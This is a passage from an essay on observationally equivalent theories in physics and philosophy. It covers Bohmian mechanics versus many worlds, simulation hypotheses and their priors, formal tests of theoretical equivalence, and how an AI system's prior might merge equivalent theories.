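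One Bohmian reply, from Jean Bricmont, is that the existing Bohmian field models already give all the usual predictions. Wallace answers that this claim needs a calculation. He suggests calculating the collision of an electron with a positron, including the first corrections from field theory, and following the result all the way to a visible record. None of the models he reviews provides this calculation.

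Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici object that ordinary field theory isn't mathematically consistent either, since its calculations produce infinities. Wallace considers this objection fifty years out of date. Physicists now treat field theories as approximations that hold above a certain distance, which explains why the infinities do no harm. His reply defends the predictions persuasively, but it also means that field theory, which many worlds is supposed to interpret, isn't a complete description of the world at the smallest scales.

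Craig Callender and Matthias Egg argue that the range of a theory's predictions is one virtue among several, and that Bohmians can reasonably care more about clarity and explanation. Wallace replies that getting the data right is a requirement. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and agrees with it for slow objects in weak gravity, yet nobody thinks the evidence leaves the choice between them open. Callender also compares supporters of many worlds, who take over the standard formalism, to thieves who boast about how little they had to work. Wallace says that thousands of physicists did that work, and that its success is a reason to believe the formalism.

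Wallace makes a strong case about the theories that exist now, and it means that nobody can yet compare the length of a Bohmian program for all of known physics with that of a many-worlds program. His case leaves open whether such a Bohmian program is possible, and he accepts that there would be real underdetermination if someone produced one.

### Deutsch's reversible observer

In 1985, Deutsch proposed an experiment that would distinguish the many-worlds interpretation from the view that observation causes collapse. The experiment needs an observer whose physical processes can all be reversed, such as an artificial mind on a quantum computer.

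The experimenters prepare an electron with its spin pointing right. This state is an equal combination of up and down, so a measurement along the vertical axis should give each result half the time. The observer makes that measurement and writes a note stating that it has seen one definite result, without saying which. The experimenters then reverse everything, including the observer's memory of the result, except the note, and measure whether the spin points left or right.

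If the observation caused no collapse, the reversal brings the two branches back together and restores the original state, so the spin always points right. The note has the same wording in both branches, so it doesn't prevent this. If the observation caused a collapse to up or down, the reversal acts on only one branch, and the final measurement gives left half the time. Ten runs that all gave right would favour the theory without collapse by 1,024 (2^10) to 1.

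The experiment is far beyond present technology. A commenter on *Demystifying Born's rule* cites an estimate by the physicist Roland Omnès that a device able to perform a similar experiment on a human observer would need so many parts that their number would have about a billion billion digits. An observer on a quantum computer could be much smaller, but it might then be too small to trigger collapse in GRW's theory, where collapse depends on how many particles are in different places, not on whether anybody is observing.

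The experiment also can't distinguish many worlds from Bohm's theory. The wavefunction never collapses in Bohm's theory either, so the reversal restores it and the spin always points right.

### What physicists believe

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* surveyed researchers about its interpretation. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports that they disagreed deeply. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that the Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, followed by views on which the wavefunction expresses an observer's knowledge or beliefs, and then by many worlds.

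Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025) gives more figures from the *Nature* survey. Asked about the wavefunction, 47% of respondents called it a mathematical tool and 36% a representation of physical reality. They split 45% to 45% on whether there is a boundary between the quantum and classical worlds. Only 24% were confident that their preferred interpretation was correct. *Nature* contacted over 15,000 researchers, as well as people attending a centenary meeting, and received just over 1,000 answers. The response rate was around 7%, so the survey may overrepresent physicists who care about these questions.

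Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* reports that 58% of respondents think experimental results will help decide between the theories. That is a reasonable hope for collapse theories, but not for every pair of interpretations.

### Which theories remain equivalent

Collapse theories make different predictions from many worlds and Bohm's theory. Present experiments are consistent with all three, but better ones could find a deviation from standard quantum predictions or exclude the remaining values of the collapse rate λ.

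Many worlds and Bohm's theory make the same predictions for slow particles, provided that the starting positions follow the Born rule. *Demystifying Born's rule* notes that there would be measurable effects if we could learn more about the positions than this rule allows. Some Bohmians think the particles only settled into the Born distribution over time, as a gas settles into an even temperature. A theory in which some particles haven't yet settled makes different predictions from many worlds. Extending the equivalence to all of physics would require a Bohmian field theory that doesn't exist yet.

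A simpler way to construct an equivalent rival to many worlds also works for field theory. It starts with any many-worlds program that outputs an observer's data and adds the claim that only the branch the program selects is real, while the rest of the wavefunction is just part of the calculation. The predictions stay the same, even for Deutsch's experiment. Wallace points out that the division into branches is approximate, so Bohmians wouldn't accept a basic law that referred to it. But the program already needs an exact rule for dividing branches in order to output any data. It is a further question whether the two versions count as separate theories.

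Bohm's approach also produces a family of equivalent theories. In relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and no observer's answer is more correct than another's. The guidance equation requires a single correct answer, because the velocity of one particle can depend on where distant particles are at the same moment. The physicist John Bell wrote that one such theory has a preferred frame of reference, but that no experiment could reveal which frame it is. Each choice of frame gives a different theory with the same predictions, just as each value of v did for Newton's absolute space.

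## Simulation hypotheses

If we live in a simulation, a computer outside our world produces everything in it, which would be a much larger hidden feature than Bohm's preferred frame. "We live in a simulation" covers at least three hypotheses, though people often discuss it as one. They differ in what the people inside could observe. Some simulations would leave traces that physicists could find now. Others would match an ordinary world so far but depart from it later. A perfect simulation would never depart from it, so only this kind is observationally equivalent to an unsimulated world.

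"Perfect" here refers to what people can observe, not to the machinery. A program that takes shortcuts still counts as perfect if nobody inside could ever notice them. (The philosopher David Chalmers holds that a simulated world would be as real as any other, which is a separate question from whether we live in one.)

### Traces of a grid

Physicists already simulate regions of space a few times wider than a proton by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would observe if our universe were a simulation of this kind. They assumed a cubic grid and an early program that lacked the corrections physicists now use to reduce the grid's effects.

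On a cubic grid, moving along an edge is different from moving along a diagonal, and the difference would be greatest for the particles with the most energy. In ordinary physics, protons above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the big bang. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space, explains that on a grid this limit would depend on a proton's direction of travel. The highest-energy cosmic rays would then form a cubic pattern across the sky.

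Cosmic rays reach such high energies that the grid points can't be more than about 10^−27 metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. Beane and colleagues also calculated the spacing that would explain the mismatch, as of 2012, between the measured and predicted magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. That spacing was nearly 3,000 times the cosmic-ray limit.

Failing to find the pattern rules out only the coarser grids. Beane and colleagues accept that all but the earliest simulations would probably include the corrections, which would hide most of the effects. They argue that a simulator with finite resources must still leave some space between the points, so discovery is always possible in principle. But finding the pattern would not show that space is simulated, because a natural grid would produce the same cosmic rays. The discovery would make both kinds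 of grid more probable and leave their relative odds unchanged.

### Departures that have not happened yet

A simulation could also match an ordinary world until some date and then change. The hosts (whoever runs the computer) might intervene, or the program might contain an error that has not yet had any effect. A theory that predicts such a change fits all the evidence so far as well as ordinary physics does, but the two are not observationally equivalent, because they predict different observations after that date. If the predicted change is that the hosts switch the computer off, nobody inside will observe it. The theory still gives zero probability to any record that continues past the date, so such a record would refute it.

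A simplicity prior in an ordinary language gives each of these theories very little weight. Picking out one second in the next century takes about 32 bits. If describing the change takes another 20, a theory with a particular date starts 2^52 times less probable than the same physics without a change. Adding up the weights of all three billion or so possible dates gives odds of roughly 1.4 million to 1 against such a change within the century. Each second that passes without a change eliminates one date. In a language like Neth's "gruesome" machines, which give more weight to patterns that switch, the odds could start out in favour of a change.

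### Perfect simulations

Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that two conditions are sufficient for one universe to simulate another. The host universe must contain a universal computer whose memory can grow without limit, and a computer must be able to calculate how the simulated universe develops. The two universes can have completely different laws. Wolpert does not claim that our universe or any other meets these conditions.

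People inside such a simulation could not detect it. Wolpert imagines hosts who run our world in encrypted form and then lose the key. The hosts would then see our history as random noise, though our lives would go on as usual.

A universe that meets both conditions can simulate itself. Wolpert proves this with Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can be written to use its own code. The computer can calculate the state of the whole universe, including itself, at a chosen future time, as long as it is allowed to finish after that time. We could then be both running the simulation and living in it.

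Wolpert adds that a self-simulation might be accurate only up to some future time, and that we can never rule out being in one of these. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. The theorem doesn't show that the question is undecidable for our universe in particular. His conclusion is still reasonable, since no past observation can rule out that the simulation will become inaccurate later.

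*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) discusses the objection that the simulation hypothesis has no meaning, because nobody can falsify a perfect simulation and an imperfect one isn't a simulation. The second half is wrong, because a simulation run on the grid that Beane and colleagues describe would be imperfect but still a simulation, and physicists can look for the grid.

### Comparing program lengths

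A simulated world seems to need a longer description than an unsimulated one. Besides our physics, the program has to state the physics of the host world and include a pointer, meaning directions for finding our simulation in it. Suppose that, in a language built around our own physics, our laws take 1,000 bits, the host's laws 600 and the pointer 50. (Both theories also need starting conditions and directions to the observer, which cancel.)

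| | Unsimulated world | Perfect simulation | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language built around our physics | 1,000 bits | 1,650 bits | 2^650 to 1 against simulation |
| Language built around the host's physics | 30 bits | 20 bits | 1,024 to 1 for simulation |

In the language of the second row, every program describes something that happens on a computer in the host world, unless the program specifies otherwise. The hosts have simulated our world so often that the language includes a subroutine for it, which a program can call with 20 bits. The unsimulated theory can use the same subroutine, but needs another 10 bits to specify that the host world doesn't exist. If the unsimulated theory had to specify our physics in full instead of calling the subroutine, the odds in favour of simulation would be far higher.

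The hosts would find this second language natural, though it may seem contrived to us. Lewis's natural properties don't settle which language to use, because if we live in a simulation, the natural properties are presumably those of the host world.

If the host's laws are the same as ours, the program needs to include them only once. In the language built around our physics, the simulation then takes 1,050 bits, and the odds against it fall from 2^650:1 to 2^50:1, or about a quadrillion to one.

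### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument about simulations in 2003. It relies on counting people rather than the bits in a description, and it concerns "posthuman" civilisations, which are advanced enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

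Bostrom reasons that a civilisation able to run one ancestor simulation could probably run a great many. If even a modest share of civilisations did so, simulated people would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Someone who can't tell which group they belong to should then believe they are probably in the larger one. Bostrom doesn't claim that we live in a simulation, since either of the other two claims could be true instead.

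Bostrom's argument also makes a different comparison from the program-length argument. He considers a single world containing both simulated and unsimulated people, and asks which of them we are. The world's laws take the same number of bits to describe either way, so only the lengths of the pointers can differ.

Suppose this world contains one unsimulated human history and 1,024 perfect simulations of it, all with the same number of people. Counting people gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that we are simulated. Now suppose a pointer to the unsimulated history takes 5 bits. A pointer to a simulation takes 15 bits to find the computer and another 10 to choose one of the 1,024 simulations on it. Each simulation has a weight of 2^−25, so together they have a weight of 2^−15, while the unsimulated history has a weight of 2^−5. These weights give odds of 1,024 to 1 that we are *not* simulated.

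Adding more simulations would not change this second result. Doubling their number adds one bit to each pointer, which halves the weight of each simulation and leaves their total weight the same. In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, the number of simulations determines the odds.

Counting the histories is equivalent to using a code in which the pointers to all 1,025 have the same length. A code that gives shorter pointers to histories involving less machinery is also reasonable. No observation favours either code, because the people in all 1,025 histories have the same experiences.

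*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls simple counting naive and replaces it with a calculation based on program length. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* considers a third way of weighting observers, by the energy needed to compute their minds. If each simulated mind uses a millionth of the energy of a human brain, the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1 in favour with a billion simulations and 1,000 to 1 against with a thousand.

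Wolpert objects to assigning any probabilities to simulation hypotheses. There are infinitely many computable universes, so giving each the same positive probability would make the total infinite. A universe that simulates itself also contains simulations within simulations without end, so it is unclear how many copies of us to count. Both are serious problems for counting. A simplicity prior avoids the first, but it depends on the choice of description language. Wolpert also doubts that a degree of belief means anything when no decision depends on it.

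### Kipping's calculation

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, points out that counting assumes that simulations exist. He combines Bostrom's first two claims into a "physical hypothesis", in which nobody ever creates simulated people. The alternative is that a base civilisation creates simulations, some of which may contain further simulations, making N simulations in total.

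Kipping gives each hypothesis a starting probability of one half. His only data are that we exist and think, which both hypotheses predict with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay at one half. If simulations exist, he treats us as equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 realities. The probability that we are simulated is therefore

1/2 × N / (N + 1)

which is always below 50% but approaches it as N grows.

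Replacing the 1/2 with other starting probabilities shows how much depends on it.

| Starting probability that simulations exist | We are simulated, if N = 9 | We are simulated, if N is huge |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 99% |
| 1/2 (Kipping) | 45% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 33% |
| 1 in a million | under 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If there are many simulations, the probability that we are simulated is almost exactly the starting probability of the simulation hypothesis. In *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Kipping told Scientific American that he relied on the principle of indifference, which treats hypotheses as equally probable when there are no data or leanings. But the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. If we treat Bostrom's three claims as equally probable alternatives, the probability that we are simulated is at most a third. Kipping also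 accepts that equal weights may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is much more complex. A 20-bit penalty for this complexity would reduce its starting probability to about one in a million.

Kipping repeats the calculation, adding the observation that humanity has not created any simulated people. If every civilisation that runs simulations runs ten, about 90% of realities contain no simulations of their own, so this observation counts slightly against the simulation hypothesis. The probability that we are simulated becomes 47%.

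Creating simulated people ourselves would have a much larger effect. It would refute the physical hypothesis, and under Kipping's formula it would then be very probable that we are simulated. His two hypotheses are therefore not observationally equivalent. But this evidence would show only that simulations exist. Concluding that we are in one would still depend on giving every reality the same weight.

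### Energy limits

Several physicists have argued that simulating our world is impossible. After a 2017 paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on the difficulty of simulating certain quantum systems, news reports announced a proof that we don't live in a simulation. Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, replied that nobody had falsified the simulation hypothesis and that it remains unfalsifiable. The hypothesis is unfalsifiable if the simulation is perfect, but not if it leaves traces.

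Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the fact that computing takes energy. He takes the greatest amount of information that a region of space can hold according to current physics, then multiplies it by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. He considers three cases:

- **The visible universe in full detail.** This takes 3.5 × 10^124 bits and about 3 × 10^30 times as much energy as the visible universe contains.
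- **The Earth in full detail.** This takes about 10^75 bits. Setting up the simulation would use roughly the energy released by converting all the stars in a globular cluster, and each further time step would use about as much again.
- **The Earth in just enough detail to match experiments.** High-energy neutrinos pass right through the planet, and Vazza uses their wavelength, about 10^−21 centimetres, as the coarsest resolution allowed. This takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits, but only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

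The obstacle in the last case is speed. Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would take a geologically long time to simulate one second on Earth. People inside would not notice the delay, so it makes the simulation impractical for the hosts but does not rule it out.

All of this assumes that the host world has our physics. Vazza also varied six physical constants, each over 20 orders of magnitude, and found that some combinations would let a host simulate the less detailed Earth in real time with the power of a nuclear reactor. If the host has entirely different laws, he considers the question untestable. He compares us to characters in *Pac-Man*, who could never discover from inside the game that our universe has gravity or a third dimension.

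Kipping had already objected to such arguments on the grounds that the hosts could compute only what somebody observes. Vazza replies that people's experiences have to agree, and that once people do experiments, keeping their experiences consistent requires a very detailed model of the Earth. It seems possible, though, to generate consistent detector readings without tracking every undetected neutrino.

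Bostrom's own estimate was much lower, at about 10^33 to 10^36 operations for a whole simulated world, according to Gwern's *Simulation Inferences*. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza's paper with a commentary in the same journal. Their summary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that his limits don't address Bostrom's basic premise.

Vazza's limits therefore don't rule out a perfect simulation, but they may affect its prior. In a language built around our physics, the simulation theory is shortest if the host has the same laws we do. If such a host can't run the simulation, the theory has to specify different laws for the host, which makes it longer.

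### Undecidable truths

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, try to rule out every simulation, however much energy its host has. They treat a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms and rules for deriving consequences from them. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues argue that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact states of black holes, and that nature must therefore contain something no algorithm can reproduce. Since a simulation runs an algorithm, they conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

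*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) objects that a program can run without proving every truth about itself. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, no general method can decide whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out, but a laptop can easily calculate each next step. To show that a computer can't simulate our universe, someone would have to find a physical process that must solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has. Wolpert makes the related point that experiments can't measure the known examples of undecidable physical properties.

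The objection succeeds because Faizal and colleagues assume the non-algorithmic element their conclusion requires. They also assume that the host's computer can run only algorithms. If nature can contain something more powerful than algorithms, the host world might too, and its inhabitants could build computers that use it.

Even if a simulation hypothesis were true of our universe, observations could not prove it. Every finite record of measurements has a program that prints it, if only by listing the results one by one.

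## Counting equivalent theories as one

Some philosophers think observationally equivalent theories are a single theory in different words, so there is nothing to rank. Newton wrote his *Principia* in Latin, and it was later translated into English and French. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, points out that hardly anyone would call the translations new theories. The three texts differ in length, but nobody thinks Newton's physics is more probable in the most concise language. If T(0) and T(v) are also translations of each other, the machines in the two laboratories have no real disagreement about absolute rest.

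### Verificationism

Hans Reichenbach and several other twentieth-century philosophers held that any two theories with the same predictions are the same theory. Weatherall describes two ways to reach this view. Operationalists regard a theory as a tool for making predictions, so for them, theories with the same predictions do not disagree about anything. Verificationists hold that a statement has meaning only if observation or mathematical proof could show whether it is true. They consider "the solar system is at rest in absolute space" grammatical but meaningless, so a system that gives it a probability of 99.9% makes an error about language rather than physics.

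Some statisticians take a similar view of unobserved variables. People who do well on one language test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by an unobserved factor called verbal ability. Brian Everitt wrote in 1984 that such variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). For Everitt, verbal ability is shorthand for the correlations between the tests.

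Verificationism treats too many theories as equivalent. In Yudkowsky's example, a spaceship travels beyond the range of any signal. The people left behind could never observe whether it continues to exist or vanishes, but the two outcomes seem plainly different. Bohm's theory and textbook quantum mechanics differ about whether particles always have positions and whether the world is deterministic, and Weatherall notes that philosophers rarely count them as one theory. Verificationists also need a definition of observation. Willard Van Orman Quine defined empirical equivalence by the observations that two theories imply, but according to *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020), he never explained in his two papers on the subject what he meant by "observation".

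### Translating one theory into another

In 1975 Quine proposed a stricter test, under which two theories are the same if they make the same predictions and some reinterpretation of the predicates in one makes it logically equivalent to the other. For example, suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one, since it describes molecules as parts of atoms. But it makes the same predictions, and anyone who noticed the swap would say that only the words had changed.

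*Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2016) shows that this test still counts too many theories as equivalent. Its simplest example compares two theories. In the first, exactly one thing exists, and it is both p and q. In the second, exactly one thing exists, and it is p. If we reinterpret "p" in the second theory as "p and q", we get the first, so Quine's test counts them as the same, even though the second theory doesn't settle whether the thing is q. The result can even depend on which theory we translate.

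The remedy is to require translations in both directions, such that a sentence translated there and back is equivalent to the original. Barrett and Halvorson prove that, for theories with no vocabulary in common, this amounts to definitional equivalence, a test the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed in 1970. Two theories pass if we can define each one's terms using the other's so that, once we add the definitions, the same sentences follow from both.

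Their worked example is group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be undone, such as adding whole numbers (including negative ones). One formulation has a symbol · for the operation and a name, e, for the element that changes nothing, which is zero in the case of addition. Another has the same operation and a symbol x⁻¹ for the element that undoes x, which is −x in the case of addition. Each formulation lacks one of the other's symbols but can define it:

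- x⁻¹ is the y for which x · y = e and y · x = e.
- e is the x for which z · x = z and x · z = z, for every z.

In the second formulation we can write (x⁻¹)⁻¹ = x. To translate this into the first, we write y for the inverse of x and apply the definition twice. The sentence becomes "if x · y = e and y · x = e, then y · x = e and x · y = e", which is obviously true. Every other sentence has a translation too. The two formulations probably differ in length by a few bits, so a simplicity prior would favour one of them, even though it makes no sense to ask which is true.

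T(0) and T(v) also translate into each other. To turn T(0) into T(v), we replace "has absolute velocity w" with "has absolute velocity w + v". The claim that the solar system has velocity zero then becomes the claim that it has velocity v. The laws stay the same because they depend only on accelerations and relative positions. Subtracting v instead of adding it turns T(v) back into T(0).

Whether this makes them one theory depends on whether "absolute velocity" means the same thing in both. Barrett and Halvorson give a simpler version of the problem. In one theory a single thing exists and is p, and in another a single thing exists and is not p. Reading "p" as "not p" translates each into the other. But if "p" has the same meaning in both, they contradict each other, and they are different theories by Glymour's test. Someone who shares Newton's belief in absolute space would say the same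 about T(0) and T(v).

Formal tests can't determine what a theory's terms mean. Weatherall mentions that the same equations describe the position of a pollen grain jostled by water molecules and the price of a share, yet nobody thinks these are one theory. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) therefore requires two formulations to match in both form and interpretation. String theorists face a similar question about T-duality, which matches a theory where space has a compact dimension of radius R with one where the radius is 1/R. The philosopher Dean Rickles thinks that both describe the same structure and only appear to conflict. Jeremy Butterfield objects that R and 1/R are different sizes.

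Translation may not reconcile every pair of equivalent theories. Quine considered whether every theory has empirically equivalent rivals that contradict it and that no reinterpretation can reconcile with it. He left the question open, and the philosopher Johannesson, who has studied it, knows of no answer under Quine's definition.

### When two models describe the same situation

Glymour applied his test to the usual version of Newtonian gravity and Cartan's version, which has curved spacetime instead of a gravitational force. Every model of the first version, where a model is a complete possible history, corresponds to exactly one model of the second, but a model of the second can correspond to more than one model of the first. For example, nobody would notice an extra gravitational force that gave every body in the universe the same acceleration in the same direction, because everything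 would fall together. The version with forces has separate models with and without this extra force, while Cartan's has one model for both. Glymour concluded that the versions are different theories.

Weatherall found that the same argument would separate two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. One describes electric and magnetic fields directly, and the other derives them from quantities called potentials. Many different potentials give the same fields, and physicists treat those potentials as descriptions of the same situation.

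Weatherall's test, categorical equivalence, follows Hans Halvorson's suggestion to represent a theory by its models together with the relationships between them. Two theories are equivalent if we can convert the models of each into models of the other and back, without changing any predictions, and always return to a model that represents the same situation as the original. The formulations of electromagnetism pass if we count potentials with the same fields as the same situation. The versions of Newtonian gravity pass if an undetectable uniform pull makes no real difference, and fail if it does.

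*Morita Equivalence* (2015) concludes that Glymour's test is too strict and the categorical test too liberal, and studies a third test to compare the two. But the choice of test matters less here than what we decide before applying it. We can use Weatherall's test to find out whether T(0) and T(v) are one theory only if we already know whether a history and the same history with a constant velocity added are the same situation.

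### Spacetime without absolute rest

Galilean spacetime, a twentieth-century reformulation of the setting for Newton's laws, treats a universe at rest and the same universe moving at constant velocity as one situation. Someone who drinks coffee on a moving train at noon and again at one o'clock does so in the same place relative to the train, but in different places relative to the track. Newton believed that there was also a fact about whether the two events happened in the same place in space itself. In Galilean spacetime there is no such fact. There is only the time between any two events, the distance between events that happen at the same time, and a distinction between straight and curved paths through spacetime.

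We can picture this as a stack of transparent sheets, each showing where every body is at one moment. A body with no force on it traces a straight line up through the stack. If we slide each sheet sideways by an amount proportional to its height, the lines tilt but stay straight, and the distances on each sheet don't change. In Newton's absolute space, the sheets are glued in place, so a vertical line means rest and a tilted one means motion. In Galilean spacetime, the sheets are free to slide, so the stacks before and after sliding represent the same history. T(0) and T(v) differ only in how far we slide the sheets, so van Fraassen's whole family becomes one theory.

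Newton had a good reason to want more than relative motion. When a bucket of water spins, the water climbs the sides, even if it is at rest relative to the bucket. Galilean spacetime can explain this because it distinguishes straight paths from curved ones, which gives every body an absolute acceleration, though not an absolute velocity.

The philosopher John Norton has argued that if no evidence could ever separate two theories, either they are the same theory or one is clearly better, perhaps because the other includes unnecessary structure. Absolute velocity is a good example of such structure. But other philosophers have challenged Norton's argument, and Bohm's theory is a harder case. Its preferred frame of reference is as undetectable as absolute rest, but we can't simply delete the frame, because we need it to calculate how particles move using the guidance equation.

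Removing absolute velocity also doesn't prove that it never existed. A Newtonian could say that Galilean spacetime leaves out a real fact and is therefore one more rival theory with the same predictions. Comparing program lengths might not help, since a computer stores positions as numbers, which requires a frame of reference. The program for Galilean spacetime could then be bit-for-bit identical to the program for T(0).

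### Merging as an algorithm

A system can merge theories without settling any of this if it groups them by their predictions:

1. List the programs that express theories, and give each a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits.
2. Put two programs in the same group if they give the same probability to every possible record of observations.
3. Add up the weights in each group.
4. Update the groups' weights on the data using Bayes' rule.

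Suppose programs A and B make identical predictions and have lengths of 10 and 12 bits, while program C makes different predictions and has a length of 11 bits. The weights of A, B and C are 4/4096, 1/4096 and 2/4096. Counting A and B as one theory adds their weights, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of that theory over C. A description language that swapped the lengths of A and B would give the same odds.

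Merging equivalent theories doesn't change any predictions, because a Bayesian average already adds the weights of theories that predict alike. The standard form of Solomonoff's prior does this by summing over all the programs that produce the same data. After merging, the system no longer reports how the weight is divided among the theories in a group.

A designer could instead give each group only the weight of its shortest program, which makes the odds in the example 2 to 1. The two methods differ most when a theory has many variants. If T(0) takes 100 bits and about a billion (2^30) versions with other velocities take 130 bits each, the moving versions have a combined weight of 2^30 × 2^−130, or 2^−100. This equals the weight of T(0), so adding up the variants doubles the weight of Newtonian physics. A factor of two hardly matters once data arrive, because the other groups make different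 predictions.

No algorithm can carry out step 2 for all programs. For any program H, let P be a program that always gives heads a probability of 1/2. Let Q do the same, except that before its nth prediction it runs H for n steps. If H has stopped by then, Q gives heads a probability of 0.9 from that point on. P and Q are equivalent exactly when H never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no algorithm can group all programs correctly. If H searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops when it finds one, deciding whether to merge P and Q requires deciding whether the conjecture is true.

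If two programs make different predictions, comparing them on longer and longer records will eventually show it. But if they keep agreeing, we can't tell whether they always will unless someone finds a proof. A practical system could merge only the pairs it has proved equivalent, or merge any pair that agrees on all records up to a certain length.

The second method can cause serious errors. A theory in which the hosts of a simulation intervene a century from now agrees with ordinary physics on every record that ends before the intervention. If the system merged the two theories and kept only the shorter program, it could lose the prediction of an intervention. The system would avoid this error by keeping every program and adding their weights only when it reports an answer. The first method leaves some equivalent theories unmerged. This does not harm predictions, but the system may report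 a meaningless preference between two wordings of the same theory.

### Kilograms and pounds

The July 2026 design for the Scientist AI allows for several correct theories. Bengio and colleagues call a causal model correct if assuming it turns the prior into the true probability distribution, and they require only that at least one such model exists. Programs with different text but the same meaning can all be correct. They describe program equivalence as subtle and say the system has to learn it.

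The paper describes two models of an object's mass, one in which kilograms cause pounds and one in which pounds cause kilograms. No experiment can distinguish them, because any change to one number is also a change to the other. The ratio of about 2.2 pounds per kilogram is fixed by definition, and the paper's causal models don't represent such logical constraints directly. The two models agree about everything in the world, so merging them is clearly right.

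Absolute velocity is different under the paper's definition, because the true distribution covers all statements in the system's language, including unobservable ones. If "the solar system is at rest in absolute space" is such a statement, T(0) and T(v) can't both be correct. The design admits only statements that are either true or false, which excludes "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". A verificationist would also exclude the statement about absolute rest. But excluding everything unobservable would defeat one of the system's purposes, estimating things like people's intentions and beliefs. Bengio and colleagues classify these as unobservable, although behaviour usually provides some evidence about them.

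### Unobserved variables that survive translation

Some unobserved variables appear in any adequate model, however different its other concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this is guaranteed. They imagine two Bayesians, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, but explain them with different unobserved variables. Once you know the values of either person's variables, learning X1 tells you nothing more about X2. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. The question is then when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses.

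They prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that its value can be worked out from X1 alone or from X2 alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Measuring any reasonably large region gives almost exactly the temperature of the whole, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant regions are nearly independent.

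Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be worked out from both X1 and X2 is information they share, and Bob's variables must contain all of that shared information. It is necessary because Bob can use X1 itself as his unobserved variable. That choice satisfies mediation, since X2 gives no further information about X1 once X1 is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2.

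The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with all biases equally probable at the start. The more common result in the first batch is usually the more common one in the second, so seeing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which result was more common in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins.

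This is encouraging for communication between people and AI systems, because it suggests that they can share concepts such as temperature even if their models are otherwise very different. A natural latent is hidden only in a weak sense, because X1 is enough to work out its value, so two models that agree about X1 already agree about the latent's probabilities. This doesn't help with absolute velocity, which no observation determines. Bob can include it in his model and Alice can leave it out, and nothing in her model will correspond to it.

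### Tables in a simulated world

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) uses translation to argue that most of the things we think exist would exist even if our world were a simulation. He considers the hypothesis that a person's mind has always received its inputs from a computer simulation of a world. He argues that this is equivalent to three claims combined: that physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level, that minds are separate from physical processes but interact with them, and that beings outside our space and time created the physical world. None of these implies that there are no tables. Chalmers thinks that discovering we live in a simulation would change our beliefs about what tables consist of, as quantum mechanics did.

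The argument relies on a view about what the terms of physics mean. Chalmers holds that photons are whatever plays the role of photons in physics, so if patterns of bits play that role, photons are patterns of bits. Wallace takes a similar approach to quantum mechanics. He thinks disputes about what kind of thing a wavefunction is disappear with a proper focus on structure.

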